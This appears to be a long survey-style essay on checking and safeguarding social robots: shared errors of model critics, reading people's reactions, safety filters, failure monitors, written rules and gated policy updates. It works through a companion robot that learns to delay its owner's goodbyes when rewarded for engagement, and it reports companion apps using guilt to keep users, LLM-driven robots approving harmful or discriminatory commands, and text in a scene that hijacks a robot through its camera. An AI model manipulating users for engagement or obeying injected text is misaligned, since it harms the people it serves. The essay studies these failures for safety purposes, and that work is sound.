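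Some benchmarks remove much of the disagreement among annotators before they test a model. When three annotators give a behaviour three different labels, *RobotEQ* (2026) adds annotators until one label has a majority. SHREC, a collection of real conversations between people and social robots, discards labels on which its annotators disagree. This makes the scores easier to interpret, but a model can then do well without handling any divisive cases.

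Models can also fail where people agree. *Evaluating Social Reasoning in Embodied Vision-Language Models* (Weiner and Korpan, 2026) tested Gemini Robotics-ER 2.0, a Google model for robots, on SHREC conversations recorded in homes. For each segment, the model had to decide whether the robot had made a social error, shown social skill or done neither. It was right 29.6% of the time with a transcript and 31.1% with a transcript and one still image, while random guessing would be right about a third of the time. The model tended to label moments as socially skilled when the annotators had not marked them.

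### When the judge shares the robot's mistakes

If the same model invents a gesture and judges it, a misconception that makes the gesture inappropriate can also lead the model to approve it. Suppose GPT-4o produces 100 gestures, 20 of them inappropriate. A critic that catches 90% of errors, whatever their cause, misses two. But if ten of the 20 come from a misconception that the critic shares, it misses all ten of those and one of the other ten, for a total of 11. Lim and colleagues did not test a critic from another model family, so we can't tell from their results how many errors GPT-4o missed for this reason.

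A critic from another company might not help either. In *When Robots Rate Their Own Interactions*, Lockwood, Mahmud and colleagues (2026) asked five models from OpenAI and Anthropic to estimate from transcripts how 25 older adults had rated their conversations with a robot. The models did fairly well on enjoyment, with correlations between 0.46 and 0.72. For comfort, all five correlations were negative, between −0.44 and −0.67, so the models tended to estimate higher comfort for people who had found the conversation stranger. Lockwood and colleagues think the models mistook interest for comfort.

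Each model also gave almost exactly the same answer when asked again, so averaging its answers would not have corrected the error, and a majority vote among the five models would have given the same wrong result.

A negative correlation in every model could also occur if someone had scored the comfort question backwards, so the finding needs repeating. A small live test gives it some independent support. Four laboratory members talked to a Nao, a small humanoid robot, and gave the conversation an average strangeness rating of 3.50 out of 5, while the model controlling the robot estimated 1.25. But the mismatch was clear for only two of the four.

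Errors can also pass from one model to another through training. Fang and colleagues' navigation system uses a small model because GPT-4o is too slow, but the small model learned from 4,851 choices GPT-4o made. If GPT-4o misses some kind of rudeness, the small model may learn to miss it too, and checking the robot with GPT-4o would not reveal the problem. Weiner and Korpan add that when a fleet relies on one model, the same misjudgment can recur on every robot instead of averaging out.

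### What a cheap critic can do

Supporters of model critics can reply that an imperfect critic can still be useful. Human feedback is slow and expensive, and many of a robot's mistakes are obvious, like a wave in which the wrist never moves. If a model catches these, people don't have to watch them.

*InterSocialBench* supports this reply. The models often missed a person's first choice, but only about 12% of their picks were behaviours that the person considered inappropriate, compared with 37.3% for random choice. In *The Robot's Inner Critic*, viewers' ratings also improved without any human feedback during the revisions. Even an imperfect filter would be useful to a developer with a thousand candidate gestures.

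The filter works only if the model can recognise the situation, and *InterSocialBench* gave its models written descriptions. *Are Large Language Models Aligned with People's Social Intuitions for Human–Robot Interactions?* (Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues, 2024) compared written descriptions with video input. The researchers asked GPT-4 and human participants what a robot should say in various situations, such as after an error. The average correlation between their answers was 0.82 when GPT-4 received written descriptions, but 0.57 when it received frames from the original videos and a transcript. The model described only half the videos correctly and failed to detect when a robot drove so close to people that they had to step aside. Newer models may recognise more, but a lobby camera supplies video, so developers should test a critic on video too.

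A critic is also safer as a filter than as a reward for RL, because RL could make the bad gestures the critic overlooks more common, as happened with the wrong drawer. Even if the critic removed every obvious mistake, the duck could still respond wrongly to the sad visitor, who might want either comfort or a joke.

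## Can people's reactions to the robot serve as the check?

An AI model that judges the reception robot from video has to guess what the visitor wanted. The visitor's behaviour is more direct evidence. She may smile, frown, step back, repeat her question or leave, and the robot's cameras and microphones can record this. Researchers call such reactions implicit feedback, because people produce them without meaning to teach or grade the robot. People give explicit feedback on purpose, for example by pressing a button.

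Developers can use people's reactions as a reward, so that training favours whatever makes people smile or stay. They can also use reactions to detect errors, and have the robot stop or ask a question when somebody looks confused.

### A reward without a trainer

Lathuilière, Massé and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Network Based Reinforcement Learning for Audio-Visual Gaze Control in Human-Robot Interaction*, taught a Nao robot to find people and look at them. At each step, the robot could keep its head still or turn it left, right, up or down. Software then counted the faces in the camera image and located any speech. The reward was

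R = F + αS

where F is the number of faces in view after the move, S is 1 if speech is coming from within the view and 0 if not, and α is a weight, set to 0 or 1. With α = 1, looking at two silent people earns 2, and looking at two people while one of them talks earns 3.

The training method, Q-learning, estimates a value Q for each action in each situation. Q is the total reward the robot can expect if it takes that action and then always chooses the best one, with later rewards discounted by γ = 0.9. After each step, the software moves its estimate towards R plus 0.9 times the highest Q among the next actions. If a turn reveals one silent face and the best next action has a Q of 5, the new target is 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5. Because Q includes later rewards, a turn towards an empty wall can be worth making if turning further would reveal a group of people.

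Training took roughly 150,000 steps, too many to run with volunteers moving in front of a robot. Lathuilière and colleagues instead simulated people, some of them talking, as moving sets of joints. The policy learned in about 45 minutes and then worked on the real Nao without further training. It failed mainly when people moved quickly.

Nobody graded the robot. Its reward counts faces and doesn't measure how people react, so a person who glares at the robot adds as much as a person who smiles. Lathuilière and colleagues describe an earlier system that came closer to measuring reactions. It adjusted a robot's speed, timing, distance and gaze, using a reward based on how much the person moved and how long they looked at the robot. However, it needed external cameras and could handle only one person.

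Later work on gaze has also returned to human data. In *Developing Neural Network-Based Gaze Control Systems for Social Robots*, Tabatabaei and Taheri (2026) trained their models on the recorded gaze of 30 people, then had 36 others evaluate the result on a Nao robot.

### From a frown to an alarm

An alarm has to detect within seconds whether a reaction means that something is wrong. Stiber, Taylor and Huang (2025), in *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions*, built one for a robot arm that helped people assemble a bench and pack boxes. Software tracked small facial movements, such as a raised brow, and classified whether each moment showed a possible reaction to an error. If more than half of a four-second window looked like such a reaction, and the arm was moving or had moved within the last three seconds, the arm paused and the robot asked something like "Is everything going according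 to plan?" When the person answered that nothing was wrong, the alarm became less sensitive for a while. A remark such as "you missed it" could also trigger the question.

Half of the 28 participants used this system, and half used one that waited for people to report errors. The alarm cut the average delay from 11.2 to 9.0 seconds in the assembly task and from 6.7 to 4.8 seconds in the packing task. Reactions led to 38.5% of the system's detections in the assembly task and 53.8% in the packing task, and people reported the other errors themselves. One participant had not intended to report a mistake but did so when the robot asked.

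In both tasks, the system detected every error that participants said they had noticed, but other errors weren't counted. The paper does not report how often the robot asked questions when nothing was wrong. Participants didn't seem to mind the questions, and some took them as a sign that the robot was paying attention. But a person who answers them is still monitoring the robot, though only when it asks.

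### How often the alarm is wrong

Three research competitions, the ERR@HRI challenges, have tested whether programs can detect robot errors from people's behaviour. The first used sessions with a robot that coached employees in well-being exercises (Spitale, Axelsson and colleagues, 2024, *ERR@HRI 2024 Challenge*). The second used conversations with a social robot or a voice assistant, both based on language models (Cao, Parreira and colleagues, 2025, *ERR@HRI 2.0 Challenge*). The latest used webcam videos of people watching robots and humans succeed or fail (Parreira, Spitale and colleagues, 2026, *ERR@HRI 3.0 Challenge*).

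The table shows the results of the organisers' baseline programs. A program gets a high F1 score only if it finds most errors and raises few false alarms. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "error" and "no error".

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People recorded | 23 | 42 | 45 and 29 |
| Task | Detect robot mistakes, awkwardness, or either | Detect robot errors, and users' attempts to correct the robot | Tell whether a viewer is watching a failure, or expects one |
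| Baseline result | Macro F1 of 0.54, 0.57 and 0.42 | 39.5% of errors found with 163 false alarms; 29.0% of corrections found with 97 | Macro F1 of 0.50 for failures watched; AUROC of 0.56 for failures expected |

In 2024, the baseline was correct 71% of the time about whether the robot had made a mistake. Mistakes took up 17% of the test recordings, so a program that never reported one would have been correct about 83% of the time.

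Judging from the 2025 percentages and F1 scores, the program found about 34 of 86 robot errors. It also raised 163 false alarms, so only about one alarm in six was real. That is about eight false alarms per session, and sessions in the whole collection averaged a little over nine minutes. A reception robot that apologised needlessly almost once a minute would itself annoy people.

The program's 2026 F1 scores were high for clips with a failure (0.89) and very low for clips without one (0.11). These scores imply that it reported a failure in 259 of the 283 clips that had one (92%) and in 39 of the 43 that didn't (91%), so it had learned mainly that most of the clips showed failures.

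These baselines are starting points for competitors. Two teams beat them in 2025 and three in 2026, but the challenge papers do not give those teams' scores. The tasks also differ from the work many robots do. *RFM-HRI* (2026), a collection of reactions to failures by a medical robot, notes that planning a trip or holding a debate is very different from fetching medical supplies under time pressure.

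A better program would still learn from the labels it was given. In 2025, an error from the user's perspective meant a visible attempt to interrupt and correct the robot. By this definition, a user who listened politely to a useless answer had not experienced an error. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their definition misses some errors, and report that users did not react to every mistake the robot made.

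### Smiling at a mistake

In public, people react to much more than the robot. For *Signal or 'Noise'* (2026), Stiber, Khan and colleagues put a coffee-making robot arm in a university hallway for about three weeks and recorded 49 people in 39 interactions. People reacted to 42 of the robot's 43 errors, some of which were planned, such as failing to put a cup under the machine.

| Reaction | Share of errors | Share of interactions, outside errors |
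|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 60% | 62% |
| Looking away | 23% | 56% |
| Shocked expression | 23% | 3% |
| Grimacing | 21% | 0% |
| Physically helping the robot | 44% | 0% |

The two columns are not directly comparable, because an interaction lasts several minutes and gives people more time to smile than a single error does. But a smile clearly does not show that nothing has gone wrong. Grimaces and attempts to help are much better evidence of an error, though an alarm based only on grimaces would have missed about four errors in five.

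People also smiled at their friends, at passers-by and at their phones. Some who had seen the robot fail on an earlier visit reacted when it succeeded, with remarks like "oh it worked this time". An alarm that detected only surprise could mistake such a reaction for a new error. Groups explained what had gone wrong in 96% of errors, compared with 15% for people on their own, but they also talked far more about other things.

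Stiber and colleagues suggest using context, such as where a person is looking or whether several people react together. That would help a reception robot ignore a woman who frowns at her phone, but it would not help when the robot causes the frown by doing the right thing, such as telling a visitor she has come on the wrong day.

### Combining reactions with answers

A robot could also ask people what they think and use their reactions to fill the gaps. Candon's Yale dissertation, *Robot Learning During Collaborations with Non-Expert Robot Users* (2026), studies both kinds of feedback. In one experiment, 71 people played the video game Space Invaders with a Nao robot as their teammate and pressed a button whenever they wanted to praise or criticise it. In the ten seconds after the robot asked for feedback, they pressed the buttons at a rate of about 22 times a minute if it asked just before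 trying something new, and 12 if it asked afterwards.

Positive button presses made up 83.5% of the total, even though the robot played uncooperatively in two of the six games. A developer who graded the robot by that share would probably have overrated it.

Candon recorded 194 people by webcam while they played a game with two versions of an on-screen partner, one that helped early in the game and one that helped late. Programs then predicted which version each person preferred. With questionnaire answers alone, the best program had a macro F1 of 0.52. Adding facial and head movements raised the best score to 0.56, and adding information about the game raised it to 0.60. Always guessing the most popular version would have scored 0.25.

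This is modest support for using reactions. Each figure is the best of many combinations tried on the same 194 people, so part of the gain may be luck. The programs also always had people's questionnaire answers about how much they liked each partner, and these answers mattered more than the faces. So the experiment shows that reactions can supplement people's answers, but it did not test whether reactions can replace them.

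People also give implicit feedback through what they do. Candon's final method combines button presses with the person's actions in a shared task, such as making a pizza, and after each press or action it updates its estimate of what the person wants. If somebody keeps fetching the cheese before the robot can, they may prefer to do that part themselves. Actions like this are harder to fake out of politeness than a smile, but they can also mean the person has given up on the robot.

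### Whose discomfort goes unrecorded

One participant in the robot-arm study felt uncomfortable telling the robot it had done something wrong. Visitors to a lobby may feel the same, particularly if the receptionist is watching. They may smile, thank the robot and ask a human instead. A program that reads faces could then misclassify politeness as comfort, much as Lockwood and colleagues' models may have misclassified interest as comfort.

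Some people may not recognise that anything is wrong. A child might laugh while a toy robot coaxes a secret out of her. A person with dementia might respond warmly each time a robot repeats a false statement, because he does not remember the last time. Neither reaction would signal a problem, and a reward based on smiles would encourage the robot to continue. The participants in the robot-arm study were all between 19 and 55, so its results are not evidence about either group.

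The coffee robot's recordings were also analysed only for people who had agreed to take part, which protected the privacy of passers-by but left out any the robot annoyed. A robot's score can even improve when people avoid it. Suppose that 60 of 100 daily visitors smile at the reception robot, and 20 of those who don't smile start using the side door. The share who smile rises from 60% to 75% without any change to the robot.

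### When attention becomes the reward

Engagement often means how much attention people pay to a robot and how long they stay with it. Developers can measure it with a clock and a camera, and the museum guide in *Learning on the Job* learned from it while giving tours. A visitor who walks off halfway through an explanation has probably lost interest. But people also stay because a robot makes it awkward to leave.

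Suppose a companion robot earns one point per minute of conversation. After ten minutes, its owner says she wants to go to bed. The robot can say good night or plead for one more story. If it pleads, she stays another four minutes 70% of the time, so it earns 10 + 0.7 × 4 = 12.8 points on average. If each minute before she wanted to leave is worth +1 to her and each minute afterwards is worth −1, that conversation is worth only 10 − 2.8 = 7.2 to her on average. Suppose too that the pleading annoys her enough that she talks to the robot five evenings a week instead of six.

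| | Says good night | Delays the goodbye |
|---|---|---|
| Reward per evening | 10 | 12.8 |
| Value to the owner per evening | 10 | 7.2 |
| Evenings per week | 6 | 5 |
| Reward per week | 60 | 64 |
| Value to the owner per week | 60 | 36 |

Even if the developer counted time over whole weeks to discourage annoying behaviour, RL would favour the delay, which is a case of reward hacking. Rewarding smiles as well might not help, because a charming plea could earn those too. The developer could stop the clock when the owner first says that she wants to leave, so that both policies earn the same reward for the evening. But the robot might then learn to keep asking questions so that she never gets the chance to say it.

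Companion chatbots already behave in a similar way. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how six companion apps responded to 1,200 goodbyes. More than a third of the replies used tactics such as guilt or hints of something the user would miss. In experiments, such replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed longer out of curiosity and anger rather than enjoyment. The study does not show that training on engagement produced these replies, and a robot in the room might have a stronger or weaker effect.

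Losing people's attention can be a good sign for a service robot. About 43% of the people who returned to the coffee robot paid it less attention on later visits, some of them walking away to let it work. An engagement reward would penalise the robot for this. But detecting errors from people's reactions only works if somebody is watching, and Stiber and colleagues suggest small talk to keep repeat users engaged. A developer who relies on reactions for safety therefore has a reason to make the robot hold people's attention, even when they have better things to do.

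### Where attention is needed

In therapy and teaching, people benefit only if they pay attention. The coach in Spitale and colleagues' challenge led people through four exercises over four weeks, and someone who stopped listening halfway would have missed the exercise. A robot that teaches a child new words has to notice when the child looks away. Engagement can also be observed during the session, while the benefit may take weeks to appear.

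A child's attention is a poor measure of how much she learns. Suppose one robot tutor holds her attention for 18 minutes of a 20-minute lesson, mostly with jokes, and she remembers four new words the next day. With another tutor, she pays attention for 14 minutes and remembers seven. Training that rewards attention would favor the first tutor. A developer could instead require a minimum level of attention, end the lesson at a fixed time, and reward the tutor for the words she remembers. If she remembers none, the attention record can help the developer tell whether she stopped listening or listened to a bad lesson.

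## What keeps people safe when nobody is watching the robot learn?

A visitor's frown shows that something has gone wrong, but only after it has affected her. A supervisor in the lobby could have stopped the robot before it reached her. Without a supervisor, automatic safeguards have to stop the robot in time, and how well they work depends on the kind of harm.

### Two kinds of harm, at two times

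Some hazards are physical. The reception robot could hit somebody, make an older man fall as he steps out of its way, or park in front of a fire exit. Other hazards are psychological or social. The robot could frighten a child, lead a lonely visitor to believe it cares about him, or serve some groups worse than others. A companion robot could make its owner dependent on it.

Software can measure distance, speed and force directly, but it can only infer fear or dependence from behaviour. Some social hazards are therefore easier to reduce through design. *Designing Social Robots for Inclusive Child Wellbeing Assessment* (2026) recommends against implying to children that a robot understands more than it does, and against giving it a role of authority.

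Robots can harm people both during training and afterwards. A robot that learns by trial and error takes many random actions, as Pepper did among passers-by. A trained robot makes mistakes less often but meets many more people, so it can still frighten more of them in total. If a robot frightens 5% of the 1,000 visitors it meets in training and 0.1% of the 100,000 it meets in the following year, it frightens 50 people during training and 100 afterwards.

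Developers have six main automatic safeguards, each of which depends on something they must know in advance.

| Safeguard | How it works | What developers must know in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation first | The robot makes its early mistakes in software | How people move and react |
| Force and speed limits | The controller caps every movement | How much contact a person can tolerate |
| Constrained RL | Training keeps a measured harm below a limit | How to measure the harm, and how much is acceptable |
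| Safety filter | Software changes unsafe commands | Where people are, and how fast the robot can react |
| Runtime monitor | Software raises an alarm when the robot seems to be failing | What normal operation looks like |
| Written rules | An AI model compares planned actions with the rules | The rules, and whether the model recognises when they apply |

### Simulation and hard limits

Simulation protects people from the first, most erratic part of training, but simulated people may not behave like real ones. Developers can also use simulation to test a policy before release. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, 2025) argues that a video-generating model can do this even for situations unlike those in its training data. That would help with rare hazards, but only if the model can realistically generate events such as a person falling when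 a robot cuts across their path.

Force and speed limits apply whatever the policy has learned. Lowering the speed helps a great deal because a robot's kinetic energy is ½mv², where m is mass and v is speed. A 30 kg robot has 15 joules at 1.0 m/s but only 1.35 joules at 0.3 m/s.

The acceptable limit depends on who the robot might hit and on which part of the body. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification, gives guidance on limiting the power and force of robots that work beside people. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, drew on it for a safety test, but note that such standards were written for traditional automation. Unlike a factory, a lobby can't keep toddlers out. Even a very slow robot can trip somebody or block a door.

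### Limits on average harm

A developer could subtract points from the reward whenever the robot crowds somebody, but the robot might still crowd people if it gains more points than it loses by doing so. Constrained RL gives the harm a separate score. The developer trains for the policy with the highest average reward R among those whose average harm score C stays at or below a limit L.

A common constrained RL method maximises R − λ(C − L), where R is the reward, C is the penalty for unwanted behaviour, L is the limit on C, and λ is the weight given to the difference between C and L. The developer chooses L, and training raises λ while C is above L and lowers it while C is below. *Navigating the Proximity-Safety Balance* (2026) applies this method to a robot that has to follow one person through a crowd. It sets several such limits, so developers can adjust one aspect of the robot's behaviour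 without changing the others. *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling* (2025) also uses constrained RL, and gives the policy predictions of where the people nearby will walk.

The limit applies to an average, so a robot can meet it while concentrating harm on a few people. Suppose the robot may spend an average of two seconds per visitor closer than 0.5 m. A robot that crowds five visitors out of 100 for 40 seconds each, and leaves the other 95 alone, meets this limit exactly. The five might all be wheelchair users. During training, the robot may also have to exceed the limit for a while before λ rises enough to stop it, so constrained RL alone does not protect the people the robot practises on.

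### A filter between the policy and the motors

A safety filter checks every command the policy issues. As *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) explains, it changes a command as little as necessary to satisfy a safety condition. Many filters use a control barrier function, a number h that is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the boundary. The filter allows h to fall only slowly when it is close to zero:

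dh/dt ≥ −αh

For a minimum distance, h is the distance d between robot and person minus the minimum d_min. The closing speed v is the rate at which d shrinks, so dh/dt = −v and the condition becomes

v ≤ α × (d − d_min)

With α = 1 per second and a minimum distance of 0.5 m, the robot may approach at up to 1.0 m/s from 1.5 m away, and at up to 0.3 m/s from 0.8 m. If the policy outputs 0.8 m/s at 0.8 m, the filter reduces it to 0.3 m/s, but it leaves an output of 0.2 m/s unchanged.

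Suppose the robot drives towards a person standing still 1.5 m away, as fast as the condition allows. Solving the equation gives the distance between them as d = 0.5 + e^(−t), with d in metres and t in seconds. The robot is 0.87 m away after one second, 0.64 m after two and 0.55 m after three, and it never reaches 0.5 m. *Socially Aware Robot Crowd Navigation via Online Uncertainty-Driven Risk Adaptation* (2025) builds a similar condition into the robot's path planner, so that the planned movements keep the margin for several steps ahead.

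The calculation is less reassuring if the visitor is walking. If she approaches at 1.4 m/s and is 1.5 m away, the robot has to reverse at 0.4 m/s to satisfy the condition. At 0.8 m, it has to reverse at 1.1 m/s, which may be faster than it can go, and somebody may be standing behind it. Delays add to the problem. *Can I join you?* (2026) applies a filter to a group of humanoid robots, one of them remotely controlled. The filter updates at fixed intervals and assumes that this robot stays still in between. The paper therefore describes the filter as a safety intervention and does not claim that it guarantees collision avoidance.

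A filter also has to detect the person. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (Azeem, Hundt and colleagues, 2024) cites audits in which person detectors were more likely to miss children, women and people with darker skin. A filter that relies on such a detector protects these people less. Developers could treat every nearby object as a possible person, but then the robot would also move slowly around furniture.

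Because a filter works with any policy, it can protect people during training as well as after release. But *CBF-RL* (2025) warns that a policy with a runtime filter may never learn the safety limit. The policy might send the robot toward people at full speed because the filter always brakes in time, which would be dangerous if the filter failed. *CBF-RL* filters the actions during training and also rewards the policy for safe behaviour. A humanoid trained this way climbed stairs safely without a runtime filter. Keeping the filter as well seems more cautious for a robot among people.

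### An approach that passes the filter

Imagine that a woman is waiting in a corner of the lobby and the robot is 1.5 m away, between her and the only door. It drives straight at her, slows down as the formula requires, and stops 0.55 m from her after three seconds. It stays there and repeats its greeting. When she moves towards the door, the filter makes the robot back away from her, into the doorway. She is frightened and cannot leave, although the robot has obeyed the speed limit throughout.

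A larger minimum distance would help her, but it could stop the robot from handing a badge to another visitor. To follow a rule about keeping exits clear, the robot needs a map of the exits. A limit on time spent near a person might cut off somebody who needs a long explanation. The developer can add all these rules but has to think of each one first.

Tests of filters can overlook the same harm. *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters* (2026) tests a camera-based filter in simulated scenes, including a lobby, with one moving person. It runs 100 trials for each combination of policy, filter and scene. A trial succeeds if the robot reaches its goal within 50 seconds without a collision, so a robot that cornered the person could still succeed.

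### Alarms when a policy is failing

A runtime monitor checks the running robot for signs of trouble. It can learn from examples, whereas a filter needs a formula for danger. Recent monitors mostly check robot arms controlled by vision-language-action models (VLAs), which turn camera images and an instruction into movements.

*SAFE* (2025) describes a monitor that detects failures using the numbers a VLA computes internally just before it produces a movement. When the arm fails, these numbers tend to fall into the same region whatever the task. A small network trained on successful and failed executions converts them into a failure score. In simulation, one version reached an average AUROC of 0.81 on tasks it had trained on and 0.78 on new tasks, compared with 0.74 on new tasks for the best competing method.

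The monitor also needs a threshold for the alarm. *SAFE* sets it by conformal prediction, which uses the scores of earlier successful executions to limit false alarms to a chosen share α of successful executions (unrelated to the α in the filter). With α = 0.1, a robot that completes 200 greetings a day successfully would raise at most about 20 false alarms. The guarantee holds only if the new executions resemble the earlier ones, which is doubtful on new tasks. It also doesn't limit how many failures the monitor misses.

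A monitor's detection rate depends on its alarm threshold. A lower threshold catches more failures, and catches them sooner, but raises more false alarms. *SAFE* plots the time of the alarm against balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged. A monitor that catches 80% of failures and wrongly flags 20% of successes has a balanced accuracy of 80%. If 50 of 1,000 greetings fail, it raises 40 correct alarms and 190 false ones, so only about one alarm in six is correct.

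*Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) points out that a monitor can achieve an excellent detection time by raising an alarm at once on every execution, so researchers also need to know when the failure began. For *SAFE*, researchers marked this by hand and found that the monitor could sometimes raise the alarm before the failure. *FailureSpot* (2026) scores its monitor at each moment of an execution and also labels when a robot recovers. How early an alarm must come depends on the robot's stopping distance. A robot that travels at 1.0 m/s and slows by 1 m/s every second needs half a metre to stop, so an alarm when the visitor is 40 cm away comes too late.

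Recorded failures are expensive and can be dangerous to collect. In *VLA-FAIL*, Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026) built a monitor without them. It raises an alarm if the VLA's internal numbers are far from those in the training data, or if the arm's successive plans keep contradicting each other. They tested it on six real tasks with two VLAs, running each policy about 80 times. Their score combines precision (the share of alarms that are real) and recall (the share of failures caught) over all alarm thresholds. It was 1.00 for one VLA on a kitchen task but 0.63 for the other on a task with cups.

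Recognising the kind of failure is harder. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) reports that its method identified the right kind 54–57% of the time on real-robot tasks it had seen before. On new tasks, it was right 13–22% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. An alarm may therefore show that something is wrong but not whether the robot should stop, back away or put an object down.

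The robot that cornered the woman might not trigger an alarm, because its approach could look familiar. A monitor trained on failures would detect it only if somebody had labelled such approaches as failures.

### Rules in plain language

Some hazards are easier to describe in words than in a formula. A robot should not give hot coffee to a child, for example, even if it moves slowly and keeps its distance. A language model can check the robot's planned action against a written rule like this.

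Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) developed a way to generate such rules, which they call robot constitutions, from real-world data. They also created the ASIMOV benchmark, with 500,000 situations drawn from images and hospital injury reports. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* reports a best alignment rate of 84.3%, which means disagreement with human judgments in about one case in six.

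Jindal and colleagues' follow-up, ASIMOV-2.0, tests whether models recognise danger presented in different forms. Given a written scenario, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the likely injury 92.3% of the time on average. On video, accuracy was 40 percentage points lower for GPT-5 and 27 points lower for Claude Opus 4.1. In another test, the models had to find the last moment at which a robot could have prevented an injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by about 0.75 seconds on average. A person walking at 1.4 m/s covers about a metre in that time.

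The models also received images with a rule about the robot's body, such as a weight limit, and had to point to objects the robot could safely handle. They broke the rule in 38.6% to 75% of cases. After extra training on only 200 examples, one of Google's robotics models broke the rule less often than any of the other major models. A developer who knows a robot's limits can therefore teach them to a model with fairly little data, at least for hazards like those in the training examples.

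These models date from 2025. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, July 2026) reports that Google's new model follows safety instructions better and detects people more reliably. The model stopped a humanoid robot when a person came near and let it resume work only when the area was clear. But the model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Google DeepMind, 2026), forbids users to rely on the model for safety-critical work, and the company's general safety page, *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* (Google DeepMind), warns that the stopping function is not a guaranteed safety-rated system.

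The same page compares safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, where one slice covers the holes in another. Combining safeguards gives less protection if they fail for the same reason, just as a critic is less useful if it shares the robot's misconceptions. If a filter and a rule-checking model use the same camera, both will miss a child hidden from it behind the desk.

Safety rules also have to keep working as the scene changes. According to *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (2026), software that blocks forbidden actions can catch explicit hazards but struggles when the instruction is harmless and the danger develops later. For example, taking tea to a waiting area is safe at first but becomes dangerous if a toddler grabs the robot's arm. Stopping may not be enough, because the robot would still be holding the tea.

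### Unequal treatment and dangerous requests

A language model may also introduce its own hazards. Azeem and colleagues gave models information about people's personal characteristics, including disability, nationality and religion, and tested the models on robot tasks such as choosing a facial expression and deciding how close to stand. The models labelled people described as "gypsy" or "mute" untrustworthy, but not people described as "European" or "able-bodied". They also accepted dangerous instructions, including one to take away a person's mobility aid. According to King's College London's *Robots powered by popular AI models risk encouraging discrimination and violence*, every model tested approved at least one command that could cause serious harm.

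The study examined the models' answers, not robots moving among people, and it first appeared in 2024, so its results may not hold for newer models. But *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, describes attacks on GPT-6-series models that human annotators judged successful in 72% to 94% of cases. The models refused none of them. The survey also describes an attack in which misleading text placed in a scene hijacks a robot through its camera, which a visitor to a lobby could try with a printed sign.

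A distance filter does not prevent discrimination. A robot that approaches one group to 0.6 m and ignores another from across the room satisfies the filter both times. Constrained RL could set a separate limit for each group, but the robot would then need to know each person's group, and guessing a visitor's religion or disability from a camera image would itself be harmful. Developers can avoid such guesses by testing with volunteers who state their own characteristics. *Designing Social Robots for Inclusive Child Wellbeing Assessment* recommends testing for bias both before and during deployment, because failures that affect one group otherwise go unnoticed.

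### When the robot keeps learning after release

Each of these tests applies only to the policy that was tested. A robot that keeps learning after release, like the museum guide, may no longer be running the policy its developers approved. Developers can also change a policy quickly. Parada (2026) reports in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* that Google's on-device model adapts to a new two-armed robot within a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples.

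An update can also undermine Seligmann and colleagues' monitor, which compares the policy's internal numbers with averages computed after training. If the update shifts those numbers, the monitor may raise false alarms or miss real failures until somebody recalculates the averages. The distance filter still works because it depends on the robot's body and sensors rather than on what the policy has learned.

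The simplest solution is to freeze the policy at release. Its tests then remain valid as long as the surroundings stay similar, but its faults also remain. If the robot ignores people who avoid eye contact, it will keep ignoring them. Freezing the neural network may also not be enough to keep the robot's behaviour from changing. The system in *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* draws on skills stored in a memory, so changing the memory could change what the robot does even if the network stayed the same.

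With gated updates, the robot in the lobby keeps its approved policy while developers train a candidate elsewhere. The candidate replaces the old policy only if it passes a set of tests. This lets the robot improve, but frequent updates give harmful policies more chances to pass. A policy that frightens 1% of visitors has about a 5% chance of getting through 299 test encounters without frightening anybody (0.99²⁹⁹). If developers test 50 such candidates over the years, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%.

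Small changes can also add up. Suppose the gate compares each weekly candidate with the previous week's policy and tolerates a 2% relative increase in interruptions. After 35 weeks, the robot could interrupt people twice as often (1.02³⁵ ≈ 2) without ever failing a test. Developers can prevent this by comparing every candidate with the policy they originally approved.

Rollback means returning to an earlier policy after an update causes trouble. Developers need to have stored that policy with its memory and alarm thresholds, and to have logged which version was running when. They also need to notice the trouble. If an update frightens three visitors a day, one in three of them complains, and the developer acts after ten complaints, the robot will have frightened 30 people by then.

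Developers can combine gated updates with rollback and keep the robot's policy frozen between updates. This suits hazards that show up quickly, such as collisions or blocked doors. But dependence on a companion robot may take months to develop, so an afternoon's test would miss it. By the time anyone noticed, the owner might be so attached to the robot's new behaviour that rolling it back would itself cause distress.

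## Where should the remaining human checks go?

Automatic safeguards protect people only from hazards that developers have foreseen, so somebody still has to look for the others. That takes time and concentration, and developers have limited amounts of both. In *Teaching robots social autonomy from in situ human guidance*, Senft, Lemaignan and colleagues (2019) tried to reduce this work by having a robot tutor learn from its supervisor and gradually take over.

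### A tutor that learned on the job

A Nao robot helped children aged 8 to 10 with a touchscreen game that taught what ten animals eat. The animals lost energy unless the child fed them plants or other animals. The robot had 655 possible actions, such as encouraging the child or moving a mouse closer to some wheat as a hint. It chose among them using 210 numbers describing the game and the interaction, including each animal's energy and the time since the child last touched something.

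At first, the robot did nothing by itself. A supervisor sat out of the child's view and selected the robot's actions on a tablet, marking the features of the game that mattered for each choice. The software stored these examples, compared them with the current game twice a second, and began to suggest actions. The supervisor could accept a suggestion, cancel it or choose another action. If she did nothing, the robot carried out the suggestion after a short delay, so good suggestions should have required little input from her. The software stored accepted suggestions as good examples and cancelled ones as bad.

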